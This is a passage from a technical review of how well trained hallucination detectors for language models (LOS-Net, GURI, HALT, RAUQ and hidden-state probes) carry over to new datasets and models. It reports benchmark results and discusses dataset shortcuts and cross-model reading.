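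### Does GURI recognise synonyms?

GURI's design makes it unlikely to work by checking whether the alternatives mean the same thing, although the mouse example suggests that it does. Step 4 reduces each token to one number before the network compares it with the others, and the random codes contain no information about which words are synonyms. GURI could learn such relationships only from labelled answers, one token at a time, and it trains on only about 8,000 answers per combination.

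Goldshtein and colleagues replaced the random codes with Phi-4-mini's embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that tend to be similar for words with similar uses. This lowered AUROC in all nine combinations, by 1.4 points on average, although it should have helped if GURI depended on synonyms. The embeddings weren't rescaled to a standard length as the random codes were, which could explain some of the loss. A larger version, which keeps 256 numbers per token and lets the network compare the candidates directly, didn't consistently improve results either.

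To find out which tokens matter, they retrained GURI with some of the codes removed and all the probabilities kept. With codes for only the unchosen candidates, it did at least as well as the full version in all nine combinations. With codes for only the chosen tokens, it did 0.5 to 3 points worse than the full version but still better than LOS-Net. The full version beats LOS-Net by 7 points on average, so more than half of that gain seems to be available from the words of the answer itself, which can be read without access to probabilities.

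The unchosen candidates reveal much of what the answer is about even when the chosen token's code is missing, because alternatives to a surname are usually other surnames, and alternatives to a year are usually other years. Their success therefore doesn't prove that GURI needs information about what the model nearly wrote.

In a permutation test, Goldshtein and colleagues kept a trained GURI fixed and shuffled which code belonged to which token. AUROC fell whether they shuffled the codes of the chosen tokens or those of the other candidates, and it fell furthest when they shuffled both. In eight of the nine combinations, shuffling the chosen tokens' codes lowered AUROC more than shuffling the other candidates' codes. So the trained detector depends on the words, especially those in the answer. But AUROC would also fall for a detector that had merely memorised which words go with which label.

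### Could GURI memorise typical answers?

A detector that takes the words of an answer as input can learn which kinds of answer are usually right in a dataset, without detecting any error. Suppose a fifth of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the model gets 60% of those right but only 20% of the rest. It would then be right 28% of the time overall, close to the 25% to 30% in GURI's HotpotQA test data. A rule that labels every "yes" or "no" correct and flags everything else would get an AUROC of 0.66. The fixed scores in the same study reached 0.61 to 0.65 on HotpotQA. The rule uses no probabilities, and it would be useless on a dataset without yes-or-no questions.

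The labels create further shortcuts because they rely on text matching. A refusal nearly always counts as a hallucination, so GURI could raise its AUROC by learning the usual words of a refusal, such as "unable" or "sorry", without detecting any false statements. On NQ-WC, where GURI's gain was largest, a response that copies a long stretch of the supplied passage can also count as correct just because the copied text contains the reference answer.

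Training the same network on the token codes alone, with all the probabilities removed, would show how much these shortcuts matter. If it scored close to 79, GURI's advantage over LOS-Net would come mainly from the text and not from the model's uncertainty. Goldshtein and colleagues didn't run this control. Even their version with codes for only the chosen tokens still received every probability. Shapiro and colleagues did compare HALT with a text classifier trained on the same answers. We know that token identities improve detection on familiar data, but not how much of the 7-point gain comes from knowing what the model was uncertain about.

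## Does a trained detector work on a new dataset?

Most of the gains described so far come from in-distribution tests. Operators rarely have labels for the questions their users will ask next, so tests of zero-shot transfer are closer to real use. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that LOS-Net did better than chance in a new setting without retraining, but no better than simple probability scores.

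They then trained each detector for ten more passes over labelled answers from the new dataset. Three language models and three datasets give 18 ways to move a detector from one dataset to another while keeping the same language model. The fine-tuned detector beat the best fixed score in 15 of the 18 cases, and beat a LOS-Net trained from scratch for the same ten passes in 16.

### What ten passes can and can't show

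The fine-tuned results show that LOS-Net's earlier training is a useful starting point, but not that the detector generalises, because fine-tuning has already trained it on the new dataset.

It is hard to say how useful fine-tuning is, because the network trained from scratch had so little time to learn. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train on batches of 64 answers, so one pass over 10,000 answers adjusts the weights about 157 times. Ten passes make about 1,600 adjustments, compared with 47,000 in a run of 300 passes. If a fine-tuned detector beats a network that has barely started training, that mostly shows that fine-tuning saves time, but a full run takes less than 20 minutes anyway.

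Labels cost far more than computing time, so earlier training would be most useful if it reduced the number of labels needed, for example if a detector fine-tuned on 200 labels matched a fresh one trained on 2,000. This experiment didn't test that, because it varied the number of training passes but not the number of labels.

A fine-tuned detector can do well on a new dataset even if its original rule was wrong for that dataset. For example, if the detector ranks the new answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.30, reversing the sign of its final weights would raise the AUROC to 0.70. A few passes over labelled answers might be enough to do that.

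The count of 15 wins also includes IMDB, the film-review task with only two permitted answers. Six of the 18 cases are transfers to IMDB, where a fully trained LOS-Net beats the best fixed score by 13 to 38 points. Detectors first trained on Mistral's HotpotQA or Movies answers and then fine-tuned on IMDB beat that score by about 30 points. If all six IMDB cases were wins, as seems likely, the fine-tuned detector won 9 of the 12 cases with factual questions.

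### How a network can lose to a rule it can imitate

LOS-Net can approximate many fixed scores but can still do worse than one of them on a new dataset, because training fits its weights to the original dataset.

Suppose a detector has two inputs. The first measures the language model's uncertainty and is 0.5 higher on average for hallucinated answers than for correct ones in every dataset. The second, which could be answer length, is 1.0 higher on average for hallucinated answers in the training dataset but has no fixed relation to hallucination in other datasets. Among hallucinated answers and among correct ones, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

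The detector's score is w₁ × uncertainty + w₂ × length. If m is the average difference in length between hallucinated and correct answers, the two groups' scores differ by

d = (0.5 w₁ + m w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

standard deviations, and the AUROC is Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the training dataset, where m = 1, the best weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. A fixed score that uses only uncertainty has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

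| Dataset | m | Fixed score | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | 1 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| New dataset, length unrelated to errors | 0 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| New dataset, hallucinated answers shorter | −1 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The detector could have learned the fixed score's weights, but those would have given an AUROC of only 0.64 on the training data, so training led to different ones. On a new dataset, the trained detector beats the fixed score only if m stays above about 0.31, meaning that length keeps nearly a third of its original connection with errors. In this example, fine-tuning would work quickly because the weight on uncertainty already has the right sign and only the weight on length has to change.

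Real fixed scores vary more between datasets than the example suggests. But the designer of a fixed score decides in advance that low probability is a sign of hallucination, so the score seldom ranks answers backwards on a new dataset. A trained detector also relies on other patterns it found in its training data, and nothing prevents those from reversing on a new dataset.

### Moving between HotpotQA and TriviaQA

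Goldshtein and colleagues give the most detailed figures for zero-shot transfer. They tested LOS-Net and GURI, their own detector, which adds token identities. For each dataset and language model, they took the detector from the training run with the best validation score on that dataset and applied it unchanged to the other datasets. The table shows AUROC, multiplied by 100, for transfers between two sets of general-knowledge questions, with the language model kept the same.

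| Trained on | Tested on | Language model | Fixed score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Gemma 4 12B | 67.3 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Ministral 3 8B | 64.4 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Gemma 4 12B | 61.1 | 68.3 | 72.4 |
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 67.9 | 76.6 |
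| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Ministral 3 8B | 65.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Both trained detectors beat the fixed score in all six cases. The averages were 62.30 for the fixed score, 69.55 for LOS-Net and 73.31 for GURI. This is good evidence that some of what a detector learns can carry over to a new dataset. The comparison slightly favored the fixed score, because Goldshtein and colleagues used validation labels from the new dataset to choose it.

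When LOS-Net was trained and tested on the same dataset, the selected runs averaged 77.1, about 15 points above the fixed score. When it was tested on a new dataset, its lead fell by roughly half, to about 7 points.

The fixed scores probably also perform worse in this experiment than they would in practice, because every response ran to 100 tokens. In the TriviaQA experiment by Moslonka and colleagues, an untrained entropy score reached 75 to 81, at least as high as most of the transferred detectors' scores on TriviaQA. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different language models and labels.

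HotpotQA and TriviaQA are also similar. Their prompts contain only a question, and their labels come from the same text matching, so a detector that learned to recognise refusals on one dataset would keep that advantage on the other. However, the ranking stayed the same despite a difference in difficulty. The models answered 25% to 30% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly, compared with about 60% on TriviaQA.

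### When the prompt includes a passage

The third dataset, NQ-WC, supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, and transfer to or from it failed. Over 12 transfers that kept the same language model, the fixed score averaged 59.13, LOS-Net 52.97 and GURI 52.94. Each trained detector beat the fixed score in only 3 of the 12, all with Llama's answers.

In the worst case, a LOS-Net trained on Gemma's NQ-WC answers scored 41.8 on Gemma's TriviaQA answers, compared with 67.3 for the fixed score. The trained detector ranked hallucinated answers below correct ones more often than not, as in the last row of the two-input example.

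Goldshtein and colleagues point out that these transfers change both the dataset and whether the model has a passage to read. The second change could matter a great deal, because the signs of error in the probabilities could easily differ with and without a passage. A model that answers from memory often goes wrong because it hasn't learned the answer, while a model with a passage may misread it or copy the wrong name and still give it a high probability.

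GURI led LOS-Net by 10 points when both were trained and tested on NQ-WC, but it had no lead when they were trained on NQ-WC and tested on another dataset, or the reverse. With HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the selected GURI runs led by 5.1 points when tested on the dataset they were trained on and by 3.8 points when tested on the other, so they kept most of their lead. Token identities seem to help on a new dataset only when it closely resembles the training dataset.

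### HALT on unfamiliar kinds of task

The change from training to test data was larger for HALT. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on chat, data-to-text, summarisation and question answering, then tested it on those and six other kinds of task. The table shows macro-F1 on those six. The second column is the macro-F1 for flagging every answer, which is h / (1 + h) if h is the share of hallucinated answers. The third is the macro-F1 for the best of four fixed scores in each row, calculated from Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities.

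| Task | Flag everything | Best fixed score | Text classifier | HALT on Llama 3.1 8B | HALT on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic reasoning | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.431 | 0.768 | 0.327 |
| Code generation | 0.381 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.397 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.320 | 0.352 | 0.534 | 0.567 | 0.413 |
| Mathematics | 0.420 | 0.670 | 0.541 | 0.727 | 0.629 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.586 | 0.654 | 0.498 |
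| World knowledge | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.528 | 0.769 | 0.585 |

The Llama version of HALT beat the fixed scores on five of the six tasks. It averaged 0.660, only slightly below its 0.685 on the four kinds of task it was trained on. On code generation, it scored 0.19 lower than the entropy of the alternatives, which is one of its own input features. HALT could have learned to use only that feature, but nothing in its training data favoured doing so.

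The fixed scores look worse here than they probably are. On four of the six tasks, even the best fixed score does little better than flagging every answer. But every method had to use one threshold for all ten kinds of task. The normal level of uncertainty varies between tasks, so a threshold that suits one can be useless for another.

On RAGTruth, part of which HALT trained on, the entropy of the alternatives had an AUROC of 0.663, not far below HALT's 0.707, but its macro-F1 was only 0.372, compared with 0.657 for HALT. The two methods ranked the answers about equally well, but HALT was much better suited to the shared threshold. This helps an operator who can't tell in advance what users will ask. An operator who can set separate thresholds for code and chat should expect a smaller gain from HALT.

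### The validation data behind HALT's result

These results aren't strictly zero-shot, because the validation data used to choose the detector included all ten kinds of task. But Shapiro and colleagues took the validation and test answers for each unfamiliar task from different datasets. For mathematics, they used TabMWP, a set of problems based on tables, for validation and GSM8K, MATH and AQuA for testing.

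Only 1,109 of the 7,342 validation answers came from the six unfamiliar tasks, so they could have moved the shared threshold only slightly. They may have affected the choice of detector more, because two versions of a network can score almost the same on familiar tasks and very differently on unfamiliar ones. Even a small share of validation data from the unfamiliar tasks could favour the version that generalises.

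The Qwen version averaged 0.678 on the familiar tasks, almost the same as the Llama version, but only 0.475 on the unfamiliar ones. Shapiro and colleagues tuned the design on the Llama version and tuned the Qwen version only lightly, so better tuning might close some of the gap. Until someone shows that it does, the Llama result is evidence that this kind of transfer is possible, but weaker evidence that an operator can count on it.

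The text classifier in the table is a ModernBERT network trained on the same answers as HALT, but given the words instead of the probabilities. It averaged 0.627 on the familiar tasks and 0.514 on the unfamiliar ones. The Llama version of HALT scored 0.06 higher on the familiar tasks and 0.15 higher on the unfamiliar ones, which suggests that a detector trained on probabilities transfers better to new tasks than one trained on words. The Qwen version weakens this conclusion, since it scored lower than the text classifier on four of the six unfamiliar tasks.

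### HALT on other datasets

Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote itself, using five datasets that were not in HALT's training data. HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, 0.66 on Movies, 0.65 on HotpotQA, 0.65 on CoQA's conversational questions and 0.59 on XSum's news summaries.

The scores compared with HALT's on SQuAD, CoQA and XSum come from another paper. Semantic entropy scored 0.55 on SQuAD, 0.78 on CoQA and 0.47 on XSum. HALT did better on two of the three, and on SQuAD it beat all seven other methods, including several that use the language model's internal states. But HALT's scores on SQuAD and CoQA differ by 0.25, even though both datasets ask questions about a passage, so a good result on one new dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work on the next.

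The comparison doesn't include simple fixed scores. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested such scores on the earlier Llama 3 8B, and the best reached 0.67 on HotpotQA and 0.75 on Movies. HALT scored slightly lower on HotpotQA and clearly lower on Movies. The two sets of results come from different versions of the language model, so this isn't a controlled test, but HALT's lower scores are consistent with LOS-Net's failure to beat simple scores without retraining.

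### Do internal states carry over better?

A hidden-state probe receives much more information than LOS-Net or HALT, so it might find a more general sign of error. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this by training several probes on RAGTruth and applying them to SQuAD. The table shows AUROC for probes trained on RAGTruth's question-answering task with Llama 2 7B.

| Probe | RAGTruth questions, settings chosen for this task | RAGTruth questions, settings chosen on all tasks | SQuAD |
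|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.572 | 0.509 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.589 | 0.508 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.489 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.584 | 0.500 |

A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. A sparse autoencoder converts the language model's internal states into a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. SAPLMA is an earlier published probe. All four detectors were about as good as guessing on SQuAD.

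The middle column is the fairer baseline for the first two probes, because the SQuAD tests used the layers that had worked best across all RAGTruth tasks. Changing the settings lowered logistic regression's AUROC by 0.12, and changing the dataset lowered it by another 0.06. The sparse-autoencoder classifier failed most clearly, falling from 0.706 on RAGTruth to 0.489 on SQuAD.

Training on all three RAGTruth tasks didn't help transfer to SQuAD much. Logistic regression then scored 0.795 on RAGTruth and 0.514 on SQuAD, but the RAGTruth score is inflated because the probe can distinguish the task with the most hallucinations from the others. Detectors trained on SQuAD also scored close to chance on RAGTruth.

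Detectors also transferred poorly between tasks within RAGTruth. Logistic regression trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. In one exception, SAPLMA scored 0.65 on data-to-text answers after training on summaries, but only 0.53 after training on data-to-text answers. This difference may be noise, since only 18% of the data-to-text test answers were correct.

Small changes to the text can make a probe fail. Dubanowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated test sentences. A probe that had learned to recognise truth should classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false.

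These experiments use fairly simple probes and don't test detectors that read only probabilities. But the results make it unlikely that LOS-Net's difficulties come only from its limited access to the model. A detector with more information can also learn more patterns that are specific to one dataset.

### An untrained method that does better away from home

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) compared trained detectors with RAUQ, a method that needs no labelled answers. RAUQ needs white-box access because it combines token probabilities with attention weights, which measure how strongly the model uses each earlier token when it generates the next one.

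The method uses a pattern in a few attention heads, the separate units that calculate these weights within a layer. These heads normally attend strongly to the previous token, but much less when the model writes something false. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly wrote that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait, and one such head's attention to the previous token dropped sharply at "falcon".

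RAUQ works in three steps:

1. In each layer, the software picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token.
2. It gives every token a confidence value. For the first token, this is its probability, c₁ = p₁. For later tokens it is cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁, where aᵢ is the head's attention to the previous token and α is a constant between 0 and 1.
3. It averages −ln cᵢ over the answer for each layer, then takes the highest average among the middle layers.

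For example, suppose the model gives "Collins" a probability of 0.40, the previous token has a confidence of 0.80, and α is 0.2. If the attention is 0.7, the confidence in "Collins" is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.53. If the attention drops to 0.2, the confidence falls to 0.21. With α = 1, the attention term disappears and RAUQ ranks answers exactly as perplexity does.

Each confidence value depends on the one before it, so a low value for one token also lowers the values for the next few. This could help with passages where only the first false token looks uncertain. The calculation added 0.3% to the time Llama 3.1 8B took to answer, while methods that sample several answers added more than 400%.

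Vazhentsev and colleagues found that trained methods did slightly better than RAUQ on the kind of data they were trained on, but that RAUQ did much better on average on other data. The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much rejecting the most uncertain answers, up to half of the total, improves the quality of the rest.

The result supports the argument from the two-input example, but it is limited evidence about LOS-Net. The trained methods that Vazhentsev and colleagues discuss mostly use internal states or attention. One of them, Lookback Lens, trains a linear classifier on how much attention goes to the prompt and how much to the answer. RAUQ also uses information that a grey-box detector can't get, so its success doesn't show that perplexity or the minimum probability would win by as much. RAUQ is also Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method, although their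 finding agrees with that of Dubanowska and colleagues, who had no new detector to promote.

### Untrained methods with settings that don't travel

A method that needs no training can still depend on one dataset through its settings. ReDeEP has no trained weights. It combines two measurements: how much attention certain heads give to the supplied document, and how much the model's stored knowledge changes its internal state. But choosing its settings requires labelled data.

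Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on Llama 3 8B with settings chosen on RAGTruth and on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on supplied text.

| Tested on | Settings from the same dataset | Settings from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.72 |

With settings chosen on RAGTruth, ReDeEP did no better than guessing on Dolly. Its score fell less on RAGTruth, but this is weak reassurance because the pooled score there partly reflects how often each task produces hallucinations. Choosing a few settings on labelled data can therefore cause the same kind of failure on a new dataset as fitting a million weights.

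RAUQ also has a setting, the constant α. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose 0.2 using a small set of Llama 3.1 8B answers from outside the test datasets, and kept it for every dataset and every base model (one without the extra training that makes it a chatbot). When they varied α on Llama 3.1 8B, the best value was between 0.2 and 0.5 for every task except the multiple-choice test MMLU, so one value worked reasonably well on almost every task. For models trained to follow instructions, they used 0.9 and replaced the token probability with an entropy-based measure.

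## Does it work on a different language model?

Operators often replace their language models, and new models arrive without labelled answers. Researchers use "works across models" to describe three different results. The same detector design may work when it is retrained for each model. A detector trained on one model may also work on another model's probabilities, or one model's signals may help judge text that another model wrote. Evidence for one of these results is at best weak evidence for the others.

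### Retraining the same design

Shapiro and colleagues trained a separate version of HALT for each of eight language models from three families. The table shows macro-F1 on the pooled test answers. Random guessing scores 0.507.

| Language model | Parameters | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 360 million | 0.593 |
| SmolLM | 1.7 billion | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.627 |
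| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.670 |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 0.625 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.659 |

HALT works on more than one model, though the margins are modest. A text classifier that Shapiro and colleagues trained on the same answers, without using any probabilities, scored 0.619, higher than HALT scored with either SmolLM model. All eight versions of HALT started from settings chosen for Llama 3.1 8B. Only the Qwen 2.5 version got some tuning of its own, which added about 0.03, so the other seven might also improve with tuning.

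Shapiro and colleagues needed no new labels because they ran the same labelled answers through all eight models by teacher forcing, so each new detector took only minutes of computing. The table therefore doesn't show how well HALT detects errors in answers that the models wrote themselves.

LOS-Net and GURI have passed the stricter test, in which each language model writes its own answers and researchers label them afresh. On GPT-4.1, they averaged 67.4 and 71.8 respectively. These detectors were almost certainly trained on GPT-4.1's own answers, since the transfer tests by Goldshtein and colleagues cover only the three open models. The GPT-4.1 scores are therefore evidence that the designs work on a commercial model, but not that a detector trained on an open model would.

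### What sorting removes and what it leaves

LOS-Net can accept output from models with different vocabularies because it sorts each distribution and keeps only the top K values. But the same probability can mean different things in different models. One model might give three candidates probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while a more confident model ranks them the same way but gives them 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A detector that had learned to suspect steps with a top probability below 0.70 would flag this step in the first model but not in the second. Models also split text differently. One might write "1887" as two tokens and another as four single digits, which changes the answer's length in tokens and the position of the doubtful step.

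A change in the language model's confidence affects a fixed score less than a trained network. If the second model's minimum token probabilities are all higher but rank its answers in the same order, the AUROC of the minimum doesn't change, and the operator only needs a new threshold. A trained network combines many inputs in ways that depend on their usual range, so the same change can disrupt its ranking of the answers.

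### One detector on another model's probabilities

HALT can perform much worse when it is given a different model's probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues tested the version trained on Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities on Qwen 2.5 7B's probabilities for the same answers, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. The Qwen version fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's probabilities, which is about the same as random guessing. The text and labels stayed the same, so the change in probabilities must have caused both drops.

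Some of the drop may come from a decision threshold that doesn't suit the new model. AUROC would show whether the detectors still rank the answers well, but Shapiro and colleagues don't report it for this test. They attribute the drop to differences in how uncertainty is distributed in each model, and recommend training a new detector for every language model.

Goldshtein and colleagues report AUROC, and their appendix lets us compare the effect of changing the language model with the effect of changing the dataset. The table gives averages for HotpotQA and TriviaQA, multiplied by 100. None of the detectors were trained further.

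| What changed after training | Fixed score | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3 | 77.1 | 82.2 |
| Dataset only | 62.3 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Language model only | 62.3 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| Both | 62.3 | 57.2 | 62.1 |

LOS-Net lost 19 points when tested on a new language model, far more than it lost on a new set of general-knowledge questions, and ended up below the fixed score. In the worst case, a LOS-Net trained on Llama's HotpotQA answers scored 43.6 on Gemma's, so it ranked them backwards more often than not. This happened even though Goldshtein and colleagues had rescaled the log-probabilities at each step using their average and spread across the whole vocabulary, which should remove some of the differences in confidence between models.

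GURI kept more of its accuracy than LOS-Net when moved to a new language model. Including NQ-WC, the dataset that supplies a passage with each question, there were 18 transfers between models on the same dataset. GURI beat the transferred LOS-Net in 17 of them, by 12 points on average. GURI also beat the new model's fixed score in 17, while LOS-Net beat it in only 7 and never by much more than 5 points. On NQ-WC, the transferred GURI averaged 68.1, slightly better than the 66.4 of a LOS-Net trained on the new model.

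GURI's only failure was severe. A detector trained on Ministral's HotpotQA answers scored 49.7 on Llama's, although the reverse transfer scored 68.9. Goldshtein and colleagues checked that the token codes had loaded properly but could not explain the failure. An operator without labelled answers from the new model would have no warning of such a failure.

The last row of the table suggests why GURI does so well in the other cases. Changing the dataset as well as the language model lowers LOS-Net's score by only 1 point more than changing the model alone, but it lowers GURI's by nearly 8 more, which eliminates GURI's lead over the fixed score. Much of what GURI learns from one model and applies to another therefore seems to be specific to the dataset. This makes sense because GURI receives the words, and the three models answer the same kinds of question and write similar refusals, with the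 same text matching used to label their answers. When NQ-WC was either the training or the test dataset, changing both model and dataset left GURI at 51.0 and LOS-Net at 51.6, both close to guessing and well below the fixed score's 59.1.

### Ten passes on the new model's answers

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found that LOS-Net couldn't beat simple probability scores on a new language model without retraining. After ten training passes over labelled answers from that model, it beat the best fixed score in 15 of 18 cases and a LOS-Net trained from scratch for ten passes in 16. These counts match those for new datasets, and the same reservations apply.

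The largest gain highlighted in the paper is on IMDB. A LOS-Net trained on Llama's answers and fine-tuned on Mistral's beat the best fixed score by about 27 points, compared with 38 for one fully trained on Mistral's.

### Why detecting training data transfers better

On its other task, deciding whether a text was in a language model's training data, LOS-Net did transfer without retraining. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this on BookMIA, a collection of 9,870 excerpts from 100 books. Language models are known to have trained on or memorised half of the books, and the rest came out after 2023, too late for the models in the test. They trained LOS-Net on one of four models (two Pythia and two Llama) and applied it unchanged to the other three.

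In 10 of the 12 transfers, LOS-Net beat every method that doesn't need a reference model, a second language model whose probabilities serve as a baseline. In three of those, it also beat the methods that use a reference model. No book appeared in both the training and test sets, so the detector couldn't rely on having memorized particular books.

One likely reason is that the 128-word book excerpts and their labels are the same for all four models. With hallucinations, each model writes its own answer, and Llama may get a question right that Mistral gets wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because HALT failed to transfer between Llama and Qwen even with the text and labels fixed.

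The two groups of books may also be unusually easy to tell apart. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tests classifiers that use only the words of a text, without a language model, on BookMIA and on WikiMIA, a similar collection of Wikipedia excerpts. Such a classifier can succeed only if the two groups differ in their wording. *Leak It* (2026) reports that one reached an AUROC of 0.970 on WikiMIA, but only 0.646 on a collection whose two groups don't differ in date.

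*SoK* (2024) reports that a word-count classifier scored 0.97 on a collection of books. Removing the first and last tenth of every book, where the standard template text appears, lowered the score only to 0.89, partly because subtle differences remained. The books released online later contained less old formatting and fewer slurs. The paper concludes that memorisation alone can't explain high scores on collections like these.

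LOS-Net never receives the words, but any model trained before 2023 is likely to give low probabilities to unfamiliar names and recent events. A detector could learn that pattern on Pythia and find it again on Llama. Memorisation probably contributes as well. On the same excerpts, a fixed score based on the average log-probability gets an AUROC of 67 with the smaller Pythia model and 89 with the larger Llama model, so the difference must come from the models. Hallucinated and correct answers don't differ in date, so the BookMIA result isn't evidence that a better-designed hallucination detector would transfer.

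### When another model wrote the text

In HALT's main benchmark, the model that supplies the probabilities (the reader) usually isn't the one that wrote the answer (the writer). *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement more directly. Its detectors use a model's hidden states rather than its token probabilities to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Each detector, called a probe, combines a linear classifier on those states with small trainable additions to the model's layers.

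Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on that model's own text. They then tested each probe on text from the other four models by running that text through the probe's model. The probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text.

They also varied the training text. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did almost as well after training on text by Llama 3.1 8B as after training on Mistral's own, with a difference of no more than 0.02. This matters for cost, because labelling was the expensive part. Claude 4 Sonnet had to search the web for evidence on every name and date. If the labels can be reused, adding a detector to a new model takes only another training run. (The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a separate test the process missed about a fifth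 of the errors that the researchers had planted.)

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one model's internal states and applied it to another model, whose internal states have a different layout. The classifier's AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. Perplexity and semantic entropy, which need no training, scored about 0.63 and 0.75 in the same tests. These results don't contradict those of Obeso and colleagues, who kept the probe on the model it was trained with and changed the text instead.

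Deng and colleagues improve transfer by describing how the states of different tokens relate to each other, instead of using the states directly. A simple version reached 0.62 to 0.67, about as good as perplexity. They then developed it into a larger detector that learns the relations and trains on several models at once. This detector transferred better than the others they tested.

So an operator who wants one detector for several language models might do better to run every model's text through the same reader. This requires an extra run of the reader for each answer, though reading a finished text takes much less compute than writing one.

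### Uncertainty or surprise

When a model reads its own answer, a low token probability reflects both the model's uncertainty when it wrote the token and how unlikely the token is when the model reads it back. Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI only on such answers, so their results can't separate the two. When a model reads text it didn't write, its probabilities reflect only how unlikely each token is to the model as a reader. HALT and Shapiro and colleagues' version of LOS-Net work to some degree on such text, and the probes of Obeso and colleagues work well. These three detectors therefore don't need the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

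The reading model probably contributes both knowledge and an ability to recognize what invented text looks like. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and that every probe did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that text from a large model includes true facts that a small reading model never learned. That would fit a detector that relies on the reading model's knowledge. However, the larger models' probes also had more trainable weights, which may explain part of their advantage.

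*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares uncertainty and surprise without training anything. One model writes an answer, a second model reads it, and the paper calculates perplexity and mean token entropy from each model's probabilities. The second model's probabilities can expose confident errors that the first model's do not. Suppose the first model wrongly names "Collins" as the second man on the Moon with a probability of 0.97, and the rest of the sentence has the probabilities from the earlier example. The first model's perplexity is then only 1.04. If the second model gives "Collins" a probability of 0.05 and agrees on every other word, its perplexity is 1.50.

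On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the reader's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the writer's entropy. Results on other tasks were mixed, as these selected pairs show.

| Questions | Writer | Reader | Writer's perplexity | Reader's perplexity | Reader's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.599 | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| TriviaQA with passage | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | 0.885 | 0.825 | 0.922 |
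| TriviaQA with passage | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.810 | 0.688 | 0.789 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.851 | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.531 | 0.652 | 0.659 |

MMLU suits this method because each answer is one of a few fixed options, so the reader's probability for the chosen option mostly reflects how likely it rates that answer to be correct. In open-ended answers, the reader may also assign low probability to a correct answer because of its wording, as the writer may.

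Which reader scores the answers can matter more than whether a reader or the writer scores them. On the TriviaQA questions without a passage, the same answers by Llama 1B got an AUROC of 0.938 with Llama 8B as the reader and 0.738 with Qwen 7B. Llama 8B also answered more of these questions correctly itself, 67% compared with 59%, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of 0.20 in AUROC. The two Llama models may phrase things alike, in which case the larger one's low token probabilities would mostly reflect the facts rather than the wording. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no relation between the reader's advantage in accuracy and the AUROC, and readers of the same size from another family often worked well. They think this is because different families make different mistakes. A reader that makes the same mistake about Collins as the writer would give the name at least as high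 a probability as the writer did.

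## Do trained detectors learn the dataset instead of the error?

Trained detectors often do worse when the dataset or the language model changes. One possible reason is that they rely on dataset artefacts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but are unrelated to whether an answer is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish an artefact from a real sign of error by testing only on data from the training distribution, so they need separate controls.

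### Flagging by task on RAGTruth

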